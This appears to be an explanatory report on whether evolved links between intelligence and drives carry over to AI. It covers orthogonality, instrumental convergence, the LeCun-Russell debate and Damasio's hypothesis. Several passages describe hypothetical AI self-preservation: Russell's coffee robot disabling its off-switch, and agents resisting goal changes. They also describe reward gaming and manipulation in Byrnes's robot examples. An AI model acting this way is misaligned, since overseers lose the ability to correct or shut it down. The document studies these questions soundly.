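# Do evolutionary constraints on minds carry over to engineered AI?

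## What the question is and the terms it needs

The animals that people rank as most intelligent, such as chimpanzees, elephants, dolphins and crows, all have drives. They seek food, avoid injury, court mates and raise young, and most form lasting attachments to particular companions. Humans have these drives too, along with many social ones, such as loyalty to a group, resentment of cheats, and concern for status and reputation. No one has found an animal that solves hard problems but has no such drives. Engineers now build machines that solve hard problems, and the question is whether an equally intelligent machine would also have these drives.

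In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compared artificial minds with an imagined intelligent alien. The alien would have evolved, so it would not be surprising if it had motives concerning food, injury, predators and offspring, and if its species were social, it might also care about its reputation. Bostrom argued that an artificial mind need not care about any of these things even slightly, and that its only goal could be to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues the opposite. It holds that perception, learning and reasoning evolved to serve an organism's needs, so intelligence has values in it from the start, and that scenarios in which the two are completely separate are highly unrealistic.

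A coupling is a regular association between two traits of a mind, such as high intelligence and social motivation, whatever its cause. A coupling transfers if systems produced by a process other than evolution would show it without anyone aiming for it. Both sides can agree about which couplings animals show, but they disagree about which of these transfer and by what mechanism.

### The orthogonality thesis

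Bostrom's position rests on what he named the orthogonality thesis, the claim that more or less any level of intelligence can go together with more or less any final goal. A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, not as a means to something else. "Orthogonal" means at right angles. If intelligence and goals are the two orthogonal axes of a graph, each point on it stands for a possible agent.

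The thesis depends on Bostrom's narrow definition of "intelligence" as skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, with no requirement that the ends be sensible. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to any pain that will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony on a Tuesday over a mild ache on a Wednesday. His preference may well be irrational, yet he could be a superb planner. An argument that a fully rational being would have decent values therefore does not refute the thesis, unless planning skill alone brings those values with it.

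The phrase "more or less" allows for some real exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory for complicated motives, and a self-modifying mind that urgently wants to be stupid will not stay intelligent for long. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, a 2013 defence of the thesis, Stuart Armstrong grants that it is false if taken literally. He defends a narrower version, in which highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goals, provided that the goals are of feasible complexity and do not refer to the agent's own intelligence. The complexity condition excludes, for example, a goal that would take five planets' worth of material to write down. These exceptions do little to support the view that drives are unavoidable, because a mind without attachment or ambition has, if anything, simpler goals than one with them.

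Bostrom pairs orthogonality with a second claim, instrumental convergence: many different final goals give an agent reason to seek the same means, such as survival and resources. A clever machine built to count sand has a reason to stay on, even if it places no value on its own existence, because it can't count once it is switched off. Bostrom is wary of calling this a "drive", since nobody would say people have a drive to file tax returns, even though filing them is useful. Unlike an agent that values survival for its own sake, a software agent that values it only as a means could in principle accept deletion once a copy had taken over the counting. If clever machines protected themselves, the coupling between intelligence and self-protection would carry over from evolved minds to AI, but this would not be evidence against orthogonality, which concerns only final goals. A machine that sought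 company or rank for its own sake would be much harder to reconcile with the thesis.

### Three claims under one name

People defend the thesis in three strengths, and evidence against one of them can leave the others alone.

The possibility claim is that highly intelligent minds with arbitrary final goals can exist. Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the weak form in *Orthogonality Thesis*, meaning that at least one such agent exists among all possible designs. The claim can be true even if many designs can't have arbitrary goals. Yudkowsky's example of a design that can't is AIXI-tl, a theoretical agent that can care only about functions of its sensory data, such as a reward signal. Armstrong defends the possibility claim by arguing that anyone who thinks no efficient mind could have a certain goal must also think that a human society would fail to build one, even with huge resources, a million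 years and every incentive to succeed.

The equal-difficulty claim is that such minds are no harder to build than others. Yudkowsky's strong form comes close to this, holding that an agent that wants paperclips needs no complication beyond the difficulty of working out how to make them. The argument is that if aliens offered people a fortune for every paperclip, people would have no special trouble planning how to make a great many, and they would remember to eat along the way. If the same planning machinery were connected directly to action, the result would be an agent that makes paperclips because it wants them. Yudkowsky says the strong form would be false if the unpaid paperclip-maker had to be less intelligent than the paid one, for example because it needed a blind spot to keep it from noticing how pointless paperclips are.

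This argument covers only the finished mind, not the process that produces it. *Orthogonality*, an online supplement to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, includes the caveat that any given method for growing AIs will make some preferences easier to instil and others harder. Bostrom makes a similar reservation in a footnote. So an ideal designer, who can connect any goal to any planner, could easily build in a goal that is very hard to produce with a particular training method.

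The likelihood claim is that the minds people build will probably have goals unlike those of evolved animals. Yudkowsky deliberately leaves this out of the thesis, because the thesis is about which designs are possible, not which ones researchers would choose to make. Arguments about the dangers of AI tend to need only a weaker claim. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) claims only that success in training a very capable system does not guarantee any particular final goal, such as human welfare or an aversion to power. Armstrong similarly concludes that high intelligence puts very little constraint on the goals of agents people could build, and neither claim predicts what those goals will be.

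### Possible, reachable and existing minds

The word "cannot" has several senses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Varieties of Modality* (2012) lists ten. In one sense, no one can be both a bachelor and married, because of what the words mean. In another, nothing can travel faster than light, because of a law of nature. In a third, one cannot get from London to New York in under an hour, because nobody has built a plane that fast. The claim "There cannot be a highly intelligent mind without social drives" could be meant in any of these senses. This report separates them using four sets, each contained in the one before.

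The widest set contains the logically possible minds, those whose description involves no contradiction. The physically possible minds are the subset that the laws of nature also permit. Armstrong's defence moves from the first set to the second. It begins with AIXI, a mathematically defined agent that is at least as good as any other, up to a constant, at earning reward from any signal it is given. No computer can run AIXI, so it settles the matter only for theoretical agents. Armstrong then imagines an AIXI-like designer trying to build a mind that can exist in the real universe and serve the designer's goal. If the designer succeeds, such a mind is physically possible. The argument depends heavily on that success, although an opponent would have to explain what could defeat a designer with unlimited intelligence and time.

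The third set contains the reachable minds, which are those that a given process can produce from a given starting point with realistic time and resources. In *Shaping Space*, Fontana and Schuster (1998) drew this distinction between the possible and the attainable for RNA, and treated the question of which forms are accessible from which genetic sequences as fundamental. Each process has its own reachable set, and the set for natural selection may overlap a lot or a little with the set for the methods that produce AI. The smallest set contains the minds that exist.

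Intelligent animals are a sample from that smallest set, and natural selection produced all of them. If they all have a certain drive, that is good evidence about what kinds of minds natural selection easily produces. It is evidence about AI only if we also have reason to think that engineering produces similar minds, and evidence about which minds are physically possible only if we have reason to think that selection would have produced minds without the drive if they could exist.

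Wheels show how large the gap can be. No animal rolls along on wheels that turn on axles, yet people have built such wheels since the Bronze Age. Part of the explanation is reachability. Evolution makes body parts in stages, and a rudimentary wheel that does not yet turn is useless to an animal, so the process never begins. The biologist Richard Dawkins, quoted in Live Science's *Why don't any animals have wheels?*, wrote that the wheel may be a solution "in plain view" to an engineer but "unattainable in evolution", because it lies on the far side of a deep valley. Another part is usefulness. Legs do better on rough ground, so selection might discard even a working wheel. Evolution has produced free rotation at a microscopic scale, however, since many bacteria swim with a corkscrew tail that a rotary motor turns.

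A kind of animal may be missing because a law of nature rules it out, as with a perpetual-motion machine, or because evolution hasn't produced it even though it is possible. We can't tell which from a catalogue of animals alone. We need to explain why the animal is missing or build something like it. An animal that is brilliant and wants no company may be missing because it is impossible, because natural selection can't produce it, or because it could evolve but would leave few descendants. An evolutionary constraint is anything about inheritance, development, history or resources that stops natural selection from producing some possible organisms, or makes them unlikely. *Cognition spaces* (Solé, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) treats the large empty regions in its map of the simplest forms of cognition as unrealised, not impossible.

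### Selection, gradient descent and design

Natural selection occurs when individuals vary, offspring inherit some of the variation, and some variants leave more offspring than others. Over generations, the traits of the more successful variants become common. The process has no foresight. A change spreads because it helps now, or by luck if it does little harm, and a complex organ appears only if a chain of workable intermediates leads to it. Selection also acts only on variants that occur. *Why call it developmental bias when it is just development?* emphasises that development, the growth of an organism from a simple beginning such as a fertilised egg, determines which bodily variants a genetic change can produce. The starting point matters a great deal for minds. High intelligence evolved late, in animals that already had motives to eat, flee and mate, and there was never a lineage in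 which it could spread without those motives.

Gradient descent is the training method behind today's neural networks, including language models. A network is a long formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters, often many billions. Training usually starts from random values. The network processes a batch of examples and a program measures its error, which for a language model is higher when the network gave less probability to the word that came next. The program then uses calculus to find the slope of the error with respect to every parameter, and moves each parameter a small step in the direction that reduces the error. In symbols, θ becomes θ − η∇L(θ), where θ is the list of parameters, L the error, ∇L its slope and η the step size. This cycle repeats an enormous number of times. Training modifies a single network, with no population and no offspring. Nobody writes a goal into the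 parameters, and any internal organisation that lowers the error can develop. Later stages of training often replace the error on examples with a reward for good answers, but the parameters still change by small steps along a slope.

Natural selection and gradient descent both proceed by small steps without planning ahead, so one might expect them to produce similar results. But selection favours whatever leaves descendants, while gradient descent reduces an error that people chose, and it starts from random parameters rather than an existing animal.

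Deliberate design differs from both. In *Evolution and Tinkering* (1977), the biologist François Jacob objected to the habit of comparing natural selection to an engineer and proposed the tinkerer as a better comparison. A later statement of the argument, reprinted in the blog post *Evolution as Tinkering* (2008), explains that an engineer works from a plan made in advance and, unlike evolution, is not tied to older structures. Dawkins describes how aircraft designers notice a problem, imagine solutions, sketch them and perhaps test scale models in a wind tunnel. They can therefore reach a better design without building the worse versions in between.

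If AI came from design alone, orthogonality would be close to trivial. Armstrong points out that when an agent's program contains an explicit utility function, a formula that scores outcomes, a programmer can simply replace it with another. Neural networks have no such formula to replace. People design the architecture, select the data and choose the error measure, but gradient descent sets the parameters, so they control the result less directly than a wheelwright who places every spoke.

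### Five routes by which a coupling could transfer

If machines have a drive that nobody meant them to have, something must have produced it again outside biology. There are five candidates.

1. The coupling holds in any mind. Yudkowsky calls views of this type "inevitabilist". On one of them every AI ends up pursuing only its own survival; on another, an AI with the goal of making paperclips reflects, finds the goal stupid and comes to value all sapient life. If such a view were true, the possibility claim would be false and the other two would fall with it. It is also the most exposed of the five, since one capable mind without the drive would refute it.

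2. Capable thinking requires it. A simple mind might do without the drive, but no mind could become highly intelligent without it. If the requirement is strict, the possibility claim fails for exactly the minds that matter. If minds without drives merely learn more slowly or need more computing power, the possibility claim survives and the equal-difficulty claim fails. Yudkowsky has an answer for the case of curiosity: an agent that understands how research leads to paperclips will do the research without any love of it. That answer presupposes an agent already clever enough to see the connection, and does not explain how it got there.

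3. Both search processes favour it. Drives may be the kind of thing that small-step search tends to find, whether the steps are mutations or parameter updates. Armstrong thinks the thesis looks most vulnerable around here, because some process has to produce a superintelligence and that process might never explore large regions of the space of goals. Armstrong finds it very unlikely that all human-made superintelligences would converge on a few goals, since designers with other aims would work to prevent it, but finds it more plausible that some types of goal are out of reach. This route leaves the possibility claim intact. It threatens the likelihood claim, and the equal-difficulty claim too if "difficulty" means difficulty for an actual training method.

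4. AI inherits it from human data. Bostrom's example is a digital copy of a particular human brain, which might keep the motives of the original. A language model has a looser tie to people: it learns from text whose writers had attachments and ambitions. Only the likelihood claim is at risk, and only for systems that learn from such material. An engineer who trained a system on something else would break the coupling.

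5. Competition among AI systems selects for it again. If AI systems multiply, vary and displace one another, the ones that hold on to resources or make dependable allies could become common whatever their makers intended. Even without a population, Bostrom notes, an agent that can show its goals to others might adopt the keeping of its promises as a final goal, because partners would then trust it. This route threatens the likelihood claim after a delay: the first machines could lack the drives and their successors have them.

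## Arguments that the couplings belong to evolution alone

The simplest reason to expect that animal drives will not transfer to AI is that natural selection produced them, and engineers do not build AI that way. Tony Zador and Yann LeCun apply this reasoning to the drive to dominate and find it reassuring, while Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are alarmed by what it implies about kindness.

### The drive to dominate

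Zador is a neuroscientist, and LeCun is a computer scientist who led AI research at Facebook when they wrote *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019) for Scientific American. They argued that people confuse intelligence with the desire for dominance when they fear that a sufficiently intelligent machine will do whatever it must to survive and end up ruling over them. Humans easily confuse the two because intelligence helped our primate ancestors gain rank and reproduce. But Zador and LeCun define intelligence as the ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal, and this ability no more creates a drive to dominate than horns do. Animals got their goals from natural selection, which built survival and reproduction into the nervous system as instincts. AI systems never went through natural selection, so they did not need to evolve a survival instinct, and their intelligence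 can serve whatever goals people choose.

This argument is close to the orthogonality thesis, but Zador and LeCun also expect AI to have the goals people give it, which requires people to be able to give it the goals they intend.

Zador and LeCun cite other intelligent animals as evidence. Female Asian elephants live in close, cooperative groups with no clear dominance hierarchy. The males live in looser groups and often fight for dominance, because only the strongest mate. Orangutans mostly live alone. The females do not seek dominance, and the males fight only occasionally, over access to females. Zador and LeCun conclude that dominance-seeking is linked more to testosterone than to intelligence. They add, without giving figures, that the people who seek power are rarely the cleverest.

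Elephants are the strongest evidence here, because males and females presumably differ little in intelligence but greatly in how much they fight for rank. High intelligence therefore doesn't seem to require a drive to dominate, even in animals that natural selection produced. The examples give much less support to the claim about survival. Elephants and orangutans of both sexes avoid injury and death, so no animal on the list is intelligent without protecting itself. That claim therefore depends entirely on the premise that AI is not subject to natural selection. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks disputes this premise, arguing that competition will select among AI systems too.

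LeCun has restated the argument several times, shifting his emphasis from what AI will lack to what engineers will put into it. In a post reported by the news site The Decoder, he again called it a mistake to equate intelligence with dominance, and pointed out that the smartest person in a company does not automatically become the boss. In another, quoted in Futurism's *Yann Thoughts*, he traced human drives for dominance and submission to our evolution as a hierarchical social species, and predicted that AI assistants "will simply have hardwired drives to submit and not dominate".

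In 2025 LeCun was responding to Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of neural networks, who expects AI to become power-hungry. According to Fortune (2025), Hinton wants companies to give AI "maternal instincts" so that it treats people as its babies. He cites a child guiding its mother as an example of a less intelligent being guiding a more intelligent one. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* reported that LeCun called this a simplified version of his own plan, in which an AI could act only to achieve the objectives people give it, within hard-coded guardrails. Some guardrails would be broad, such as subservience and empathy, and others very specific, such as a rule against swinging an arm near people while holding a kitchen knife. LeCun said these guardrails would serve the same function as instincts in animals.

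The 2019 article does not provide the support that the later position needs. If AI lacks a drive to dominate because it never evolved one, engineers don't have to do anything to prevent one. But a machine that never evolved also has no more reason to be submissive or empathetic than to be domineering, so engineers who want it to be submissive or empathetic have to know how to build those traits.

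### Kindness

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that empathy will not appear in AI by itself. Their detailed account, *Human Values Are Contingent* (2025), is part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It begins with the fact that people often wince when they see someone drop a rock on a toe.

Their explanation, offered as a guess, is that our ancestors competed and formed alliances, and did better if they could predict who would help or betray them. Brains are hard to predict, but each ancestor had a brain similar to the others'. It could use that brain in a special mode, taking on another individual's knowledge and preferences and then thinking as usual. The separation between pretending and feeling was imperfect, so an individual who imagined another's pain felt some pain too. Evolution may later have used the same machinery to give individuals a picture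 of themselves.

Predicting another mind by imagining oneself in its place works only if the two minds are alike. An untrained neural network is very unlike a human brain. It has no toes and no pain signals, so it can't discover that a stubbed toe hurts by imagining stubbing its own. It must learn from scratch to model people as something unlike itself. On this account, the model could become very accurate without giving the network any reason to care when people suffer.

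Yudkowsky and Soares also think it was an accident of timing that friendship, romantic love and family love blurred into general goodwill. These feelings evolved before our ancestors were clever enough to handle the same problems by explicit reasoning. Aliens who became good at mathematics before they lived in large groups might instead have exact instincts about kinship, and treat a relative who shares 50% of their ancestry differently from one who shares 12.5%. They might then form alliances without any warmth towards strangers. Yudkowsky and Soares would be sad but not shocked if only 1% of the aliens humanity met cared about beings unlike themselves, and they consider kindness much less likely to appear spontaneously in an AI.

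Yudkowsky and Soares also point to accidents in human culture. They credit Christian belief in the equality of souls with an important part in ending slavery, and they doubt that every path would have led people to the same moral view. Because another species would have reacted differently to each event, they don't expect that raising an AI like a child would make it kind.

Soares had made a similar case in *Niceness is unnatural* (2022). He was answering people who think that training among other agents might produce kindness, since kindness helps an agent that has to live with others. In support of their view, sociopaths have not taken over the human population, and people are fairly good at spotting partners who do not really care about them. Soares replied that an agent can win trust in other ways, such as building a record of honesty, making its thinking easy for others to read, or merging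 with its allies. Even an agent that adopts some of its partners' goals could differ from humans in how patient it is or what kinds of cheating it notices, and enough such differences would leave something that people wouldn't recognise as niceness. He also thought that kindness might not survive self-examination. For example, an AI might notice that it is kind only when a smiling person is in front of its camera, and resolve the inconsistency by giving up kindness.

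Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the general point with a robot arm. Someone who understood biological arms but had never seen a robot might expect every arm to need soft skin and something like blood. Biological arms have these features for good reasons, but those reasons mostly concern what evolution can easily build. An engineer can use metal and electricity to build an arm that works well without blood.

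The comparison shows that a machine can do an animal's job without having all of the animal's features, but not which features it will lack. Robot arms have no blood, but they usually have joints, because a rigid rod cannot reach around an obstacle. Blood and joints both evolved, so predicting which of them a robot arm would have requires knowing what each one does. Engineers also choose the parts of a robot arm, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares themselves describe AI as grown rather than crafted.

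Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain more generally that the book relies on vague theoretical arguments and illustrates them with long parables and analogies. The account of empathy is less vulnerable to this complaint than the robot arm example, because it proposes a mechanism that could turn out to be wrong. It would be much weaker if, for instance, researchers found that neural networks come to represent themselves and other agents with the same internal machinery.

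### Testing the arguments for consistency

Zador and LeCun argue that AI will lack the drive to dominate because natural selection produced that drive and does not produce AI. The same reasoning applied to kindness gives Yudkowsky and Soares's conclusion that AI will lack it. Anyone who accepts the reasoning for one trait but not the other needs a further reason to treat them differently.

The reasoning is also incomplete because some traits that evolved in animals, such as flight in birds, can also be produced without natural selection, as in aircraft. For each trait, we have to ask whether something other than ancestry would produce it.

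In a conversation with the technology executive James Manyika, published in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika 2026), LeCun describes human intelligence as specialised, because evolution kept what was useful for our survival. He nevertheless expects future AI to be curious. He thinks a system that can estimate how reliable its predictions are should try actions whose results it is unsure of, and correct its model when it is wrong. He compares this to babies of about eight months, who throw toys from a high chair to watch them fall and are fascinated by a helium balloon that doesn't. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that curiosity is useful but deny that a mind must have it in anything like the human form.

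LeCun keeps curiosity in his account of AI because of its function, so he cannot dismiss self-preservation just because machines have no ancestors. He has to show that staying in operation serves no comparable function for them. He expects empathy for a different reason, because he thinks engineers will install it. He also expects people to stay in charge of AI systems that are better scientists than they are, as a boss directs talented research assistants. These expectations are compatible with his rejection of dominance, but they depend on how well engineers can control what they build, and the history of elephants and orangutans is not evidence about that.

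People who expect machines to protect themselves but not to be kind also need a reason for the difference. Their reason is instrumental convergence.

### Self-preservation without a survival instinct

When LeCun shared the 2019 article on Facebook, several researchers challenged him in the comments. The online forum *LessWrong* preserved the exchange as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gave the central argument, using a toy Markov decision process, a mathematical model of an agent that chooses actions, moves between states and collects rewards. In his example, a robot gets a reward only for fetching coffee. A person may switch the robot off before it succeeds, and the robot has a button that disables the person.

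Suppose the coffee is worth 1 and the person will switch the robot off with probability p. The robot can expect a reward of 1 − p if it ignores the button and 1 if it presses it, since pressing doesn't reduce the reward. Pressing is therefore better whenever p is greater than zero. The robot's reason to stay on comes from its task, as with Bostrom's sand-counting machine, and nobody had to give it a survival instinct or any hostility towards people.

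Zador replied that disabling people is risky, because they may retaliate or build other robots to protect themselves. LeCun replied that designers would include a penalty for harming anyone. Both replies fit into the same sum. If pressing the button adds a chance q of failure through retaliation and a penalty h, the robot can expect 1 − q − h from pressing, so it should press only if q + h is less than p. Russell answered that changing the problem changes the solution, and that his example still showed dangerous behaviour arising without dangerous emotions. He is right about the example, but the sum also shows that a reason for self-protection can be too weak to determine what the agent does.

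The same calculation can favour good behaviour. A robot that expects retaliation if it mistreats people has a reason to treat them well, whatever its goal. So goals alone can give a machine reasons both to protect itself and to cooperate, though it would stop doing either if that no longer served its goal. Yudkowsky and Soares can therefore consistently expect AI to protect itself as a means to its goals while denying that it will value people for their own sake.

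LeCun also objected that once the robot has delivered the coffee, its reason to survive disappears and people can switch it off. This is correct for a task with a definite end, but it does not help with a goal such as making as much money as possible on the stock market, an example that another participant, Elliot Olds, had raised. LeCun thought that only a very foolish designer would give a powerful machine an open-ended goal without safeguards, and he stressed that people must be able to update a machine's objectives as problems appear. Russell pointed out that Facebook had used a poor objective, maximising clicks, in a system that reached billions of people. LeCun saw this as evidence for his own view, because the company had changed the objective.

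Relying on such changes is a problem because an agent has an instrumental reason to keep its goal, which it is less likely to achieve once someone has replaced it. This is a standard example of instrumental convergence. LeCun's remedy works as long as people can still impose the change, and he and Russell disagree about how likely people are to lose that ability by accident. Yoshua Bengio, who also took part in the discussion, suspected that part of the disagreement was about acceptable risk. He suggested that Zador and LeCun might be content with a 99.9% chance of success, while Russell would not be when human survival was at stake.

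LeCun also argued that if having goals were enough to create a strong drive for dominance, orangutans would have one. He took their lack of it as evidence that goals which arise only as means are much weaker than hard-wired ones. But an orangutan that lives alone has little instrumental reason to dominate others, because it would gain little from doing so. Zador and LeCun report that males do fight over females, where winning benefits them. The orangutan example also doesn't show how strongly a more capable planner would pursue a useful means.

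The argument from instrumental convergence assumes that the system chooses actions for their expected results, understands that someone could switch it off, and can prevent this without sacrificing too much. In 2019 LeCun could object that AI systems were not like this, because they learned from an objective in training and then carried out the task without using it. This objection is weaker now that AI agents plan and carry out long tasks, though a system still need not pursue the objective it was trained on.

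Alex Turner, a researcher who writes on the website TurnTrout, thinks both sides missed the main question, which is how likely power-seeking is to be the best strategy, given a particular environment and the goals the AI might plausibly have. If the worry is about what training produces, they should have asked how likely the AI is to learn to seek power. Russell's robot example doesn't settle either question, because he chose the robot's reward and surroundings to make pressing the button optimal. But it does show that the absence of natural selection doesn't rule out self-preservation.

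### Learning rules and innate rewards

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, thinks people usually match up the wrong things when they compare evolution with AI training. *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) responds to a prediction that AI systems will suddenly become much more capable and that the methods for controlling their goals will then fail. Supporters of this prediction often cite human history, in which abilities grew very rapidly and people stopped pursuing what natural selection had favoured.

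Natural selection acts on genes, which set up a brain that then learns for a lifetime. By Pope's rough estimate, a brain that updates itself twice a second makes about 1.2 billion updates in a twenty-year generation, while natural selection takes a single step. An individual's learning disappears at death, except for what culture passes on. So natural selection shaped the rules by which brains learn and the innate rewards that guide the learning, such as pleasure in sweet food and the unpleasantness of pain. It did not specify the beliefs and ambitions of adults, for which the genome would be far too small anyway.

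Gradient descent works at a different level, because it directly changes the parameters in which a network stores what it has learned. Its closest human counterpart is learning within one lifetime. The counterpart of natural selection would be a procedure that tried a huge number of training methods, ran each for a very long time, deleted the resulting networks and slightly adjusted the method. Pope argues that no sensible developer would use computing power this way.

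This undercuts a popular argument for pessimism about AI, which holds that a process can train a mind for one thing and produce a mind that wants another. The argument's evidence is that natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, yet people use contraception and many choose to have no children. Pope objects that nobody trained modern people in the Stone Age and then released them into the present, because each person is a new training run. A child with an innate liking for sweetness will come to love honey if raised in one environment and ice cream if raised in another, and in neither case does the child carry over a lesson learned in the other environment. Pope thinks AI developers can learn little from evolution, and to illustrate this he imagines a car company whose cars explode because it uses landmines as hubcaps. Other manufacturers learn little from the explosions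 because they already know the cause and can avoid it by not using landmines.

From this Pope draws the general rule that we should stop citing an evolutionary event in AI forecasts if we understand the mechanism behind it and that mechanism does not apply to AI. The rule seems sound, and it applies to optimists as well. If AI training works by different mechanisms, we can infer little about what machines will seek from the fact that they have never competed for mates. But the rule requires that we understand the mechanism. Pope has a plausible explanation for the rapid growth of human abilities, which is that culture let each generation build on the learning of the last. No one has a comparably complete explanation of how the brain produces sympathy or the desire for status, so we cannot yet say that the mechanism behind these drives is absent from AI.

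Whether a coupling seen in animals would carry over to AI may also depend on whether it comes from innate rewards or from learning. If intelligent animals seek company because their brains reward them for it, an AI with a similar learning method but no such reward might become just as intelligent without wanting company. If animals instead learn to value company because it helps them get almost anything else they want, a machine might learn the same thing. A single drive can also come from both. The human wish to stay alive probably combines innate rewards with later reasoning about what death would prevent, since infants feel pain long before they have any idea of death.

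Where a coupling does come from an innate reward, AI designers can copy that reward, leave it out, or replace it with one that no animal has, such as a reward for correct proofs. LeCun's 2022 design for autonomous AI copies several innate rewards. It contains a fixed module, the "intrinsic cost", that computes a single number for the machine's current discomfort. Hunger could correspond to low energy reserves, and pain to excessive force on a limb. LeCun suggests that designers could also reward a robot for satisfying its curiosity, keeping human company, and seeing joy in the people around it.

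Steven Byrnes, who works full-time on how to give AI good motivations, argues in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023) that the selfish rewards in this proposal would be easy to copy but the kind ones would not. A robot that dislikes having a low battery, and realises that people may decline to recharge it, has a reason to charm them or to take control of its own charger. Pain and curiosity create similar reasons, since people might hurt the robot or fail to give it anything interesting to do. He thinks removing all three would not be enough. Curiosity may be necessary for learning, and even a wish to design a better solar cell would give the machine reasons to seek power.

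Treating the machine well might not solve the problem either. Byrnes points out that sociopaths also feel hunger, pain and curiosity but do not reliably return kindness. They may cooperate while it benefits them and betray their partners when the situation changes. An AI that valued kindness for its own sake would need a further source of motivation, which LeCun describes in only a few phrases.

To see whether those phrases could work, Byrnes sketches a possible design. Workers watch video from the robot's camera and score each frame from 1 to 10 for human company, interaction, praise, joy and pain. A formula combines the scores, counting pain against the robot and everything else in its favour. Engineers train a network to predict the result, freeze it, and make its output part of the robot's intrinsic cost. Byrnes then imagines a robot that straps people into beds and gives them endless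 heroin so that they keep thanking it. That scene could score perfectly on every measure. The robot might also discover that videos with odd textures get absurdly high scores from the network, and prefer them to real people.

These are only illustrations, and Byrnes admits that LeCun may have had a different design in mind. The more general problem is that the network learns from ordinary scenes, while a capable planner searches an enormous range of possible futures for the highest-scoring ones and so tends to find the network's mistakes. LeCun's design also makes errors harder to correct, because it forbids outside changes to the intrinsic cost. LeCun had considered such changes essential in 2019.

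Pope and Byrnes draw very different conclusions from this view of the mind. Pope thinks the mismatch between human desires and genetic success gives no reason to expect a similar mismatch between AI and its developers' intentions. He expects current alignment methods, including training on human judgements of an AI's answers, to keep working through most advances in ability, as he thinks they have so far. Byrnes believes designers could give an AI real concern for people, since most human brains contain some mechanism that produces such concern, but he says nobody knows how to write that mechanism down. If developers built LeCun's design as it stands, Byrnes would expect something like a new species of highly capable sociopaths, and he thinks research on such a design should stop until someone solves this problem.

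Pope and Byrnes are partly talking about different machines. Pope's examples are mostly language models, which learn from human text and which developers can retrain when they behave badly. Byrnes is discussing a planner that learns from its own experience and tries to satisfy a fixed, built-in reward. The planner's behaviour depends heavily on whether its designers specified the reward correctly, while a language model's depends more on how it generalises from the text and judgements its developers gave it.

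## Arguments that capable minds need the couplings

Some scientists think a mind without drives like an animal's innate rewards would never become very capable. In their view, this link between intelligence and drives holds whether a mind evolved or was engineered, so engineers could not leave such drives out of a machine and still make it very capable.

How far this threatens Bostrom's orthogonality thesis depends on what kind of motivation a mind is supposed to need. If it only needs to rank some outcomes above others, there is no objection to the thesis, because a machine that counts sand already does that. A need for particular motivations, such as curiosity or concern for its own survival, would challenge the thesis only if the machine had to value them for their own sake. A need for human-like motivation, with attachments to companions and a wish for standing among them, would refute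 it.

### Emotion and the body

The neurologist Antonio Damasio studied patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the frontal lobes. Their general intelligence was largely intact, but their emotional reactions were impaired and they made poor decisions in daily life. In *Descartes' Error* (1994), Damasio explained this with the somatic marker hypothesis. It holds that after a choice has turned out badly, the thought of a similar choice brings back an unpleasant bodily reaction that acts as an alarm, while pleasant reactions act as incentives. On this account, the patients can still reason about their options but no longer get these signals.

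Damasio was writing about people, but his hypothesis suggests an argument about all minds. If good decisions depend on such signals, and the signals come from the machinery that keeps a body alive, then a mind with no body to keep alive should make bad decisions.

Damasio's group at the University of Iowa developed a card game to measure the patients' problem. A player gets $2,000 in play money and turns over 100 cards, taking each from any of four decks. Every card pays $100 in two of the decks and $50 in the other two, but some cards also carry a penalty. For every ten cards, the penalties total $1,250 in the $100 decks, for a net loss of $250, and $250 in the $50 decks, for a net gain of $250. Players don't know in advance how the decks differ.

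*The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis* (Bechara, Damasio and colleagues, 2005) summarises the group's 1997 findings. Before healthy players could explain what was going on, they began to sweat slightly when about to take a card from a bad deck, and they began to prefer the good decks. The patients did not sweat in anticipation, and they played badly. Several of them worked out which decks were bad and still chose from them.

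Tiago Maia and James McClelland doubted that the healthy players had known so little. The Iowa group had asked open questions, such as what players knew about the game, and people often leave tentative knowledge out of their answers. In *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis* (2004), they had 20 students play the game and stopped them at regular intervals to rate each deck and estimate its wins and losses. From the first round of questions, after 20 cards, most students could identify a deck that had given them good results so far. Their answers were more reliable than their choices, and students who were choosing well could nearly always give figures that justified the choice.

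Fellows and Farah had another explanation for the patients' trouble. The $100 decks look best at first, and in one of them nine winning cards come before the first penalty, a loss of $1,250. Someone who finds it hard to abandon a habit that used to pay will do badly for that reason alone. They tested this by reordering the cards so that the $100 decks no longer had an early advantage, and the patients then played about as well as healthy people.

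Bechara and colleagues replied that the hypothesis concerns emotional signals and does not depend on how much players consciously know. They consider patients who know which decks are bad but still choose them important evidence, because something must connect knowing to doing. Giving up a habit takes a signal to stop, which they also consider emotional. Maia and McClelland (2005) answered that the damaged region connects directly to the striatum, a deeper structure that helps select actions, so a stop signal need not pass through the body. They claimed only that no existing evidence required the hypothesis, not that they had disproved it.

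Reviewers still disagree about whether bodily responses play an important role in emotion. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* calls the evidence against this "rather overwhelming", while *Emotion, rationality, and decision-making* reports defenders' reply that none of the criticisms is fatal.

Even if Damasio is right about people, the conclusion about all minds does not follow. His patients lost a signal that their brains evolved to use, but a mind built differently may not need that signal, just as an electric car does not need a petrol car's fuel pump. Damasio also allows for an "as-if loop", in which the brain represents a bodily reaction that isn't happening, so his hypothesis depends more on the signal than on a body.

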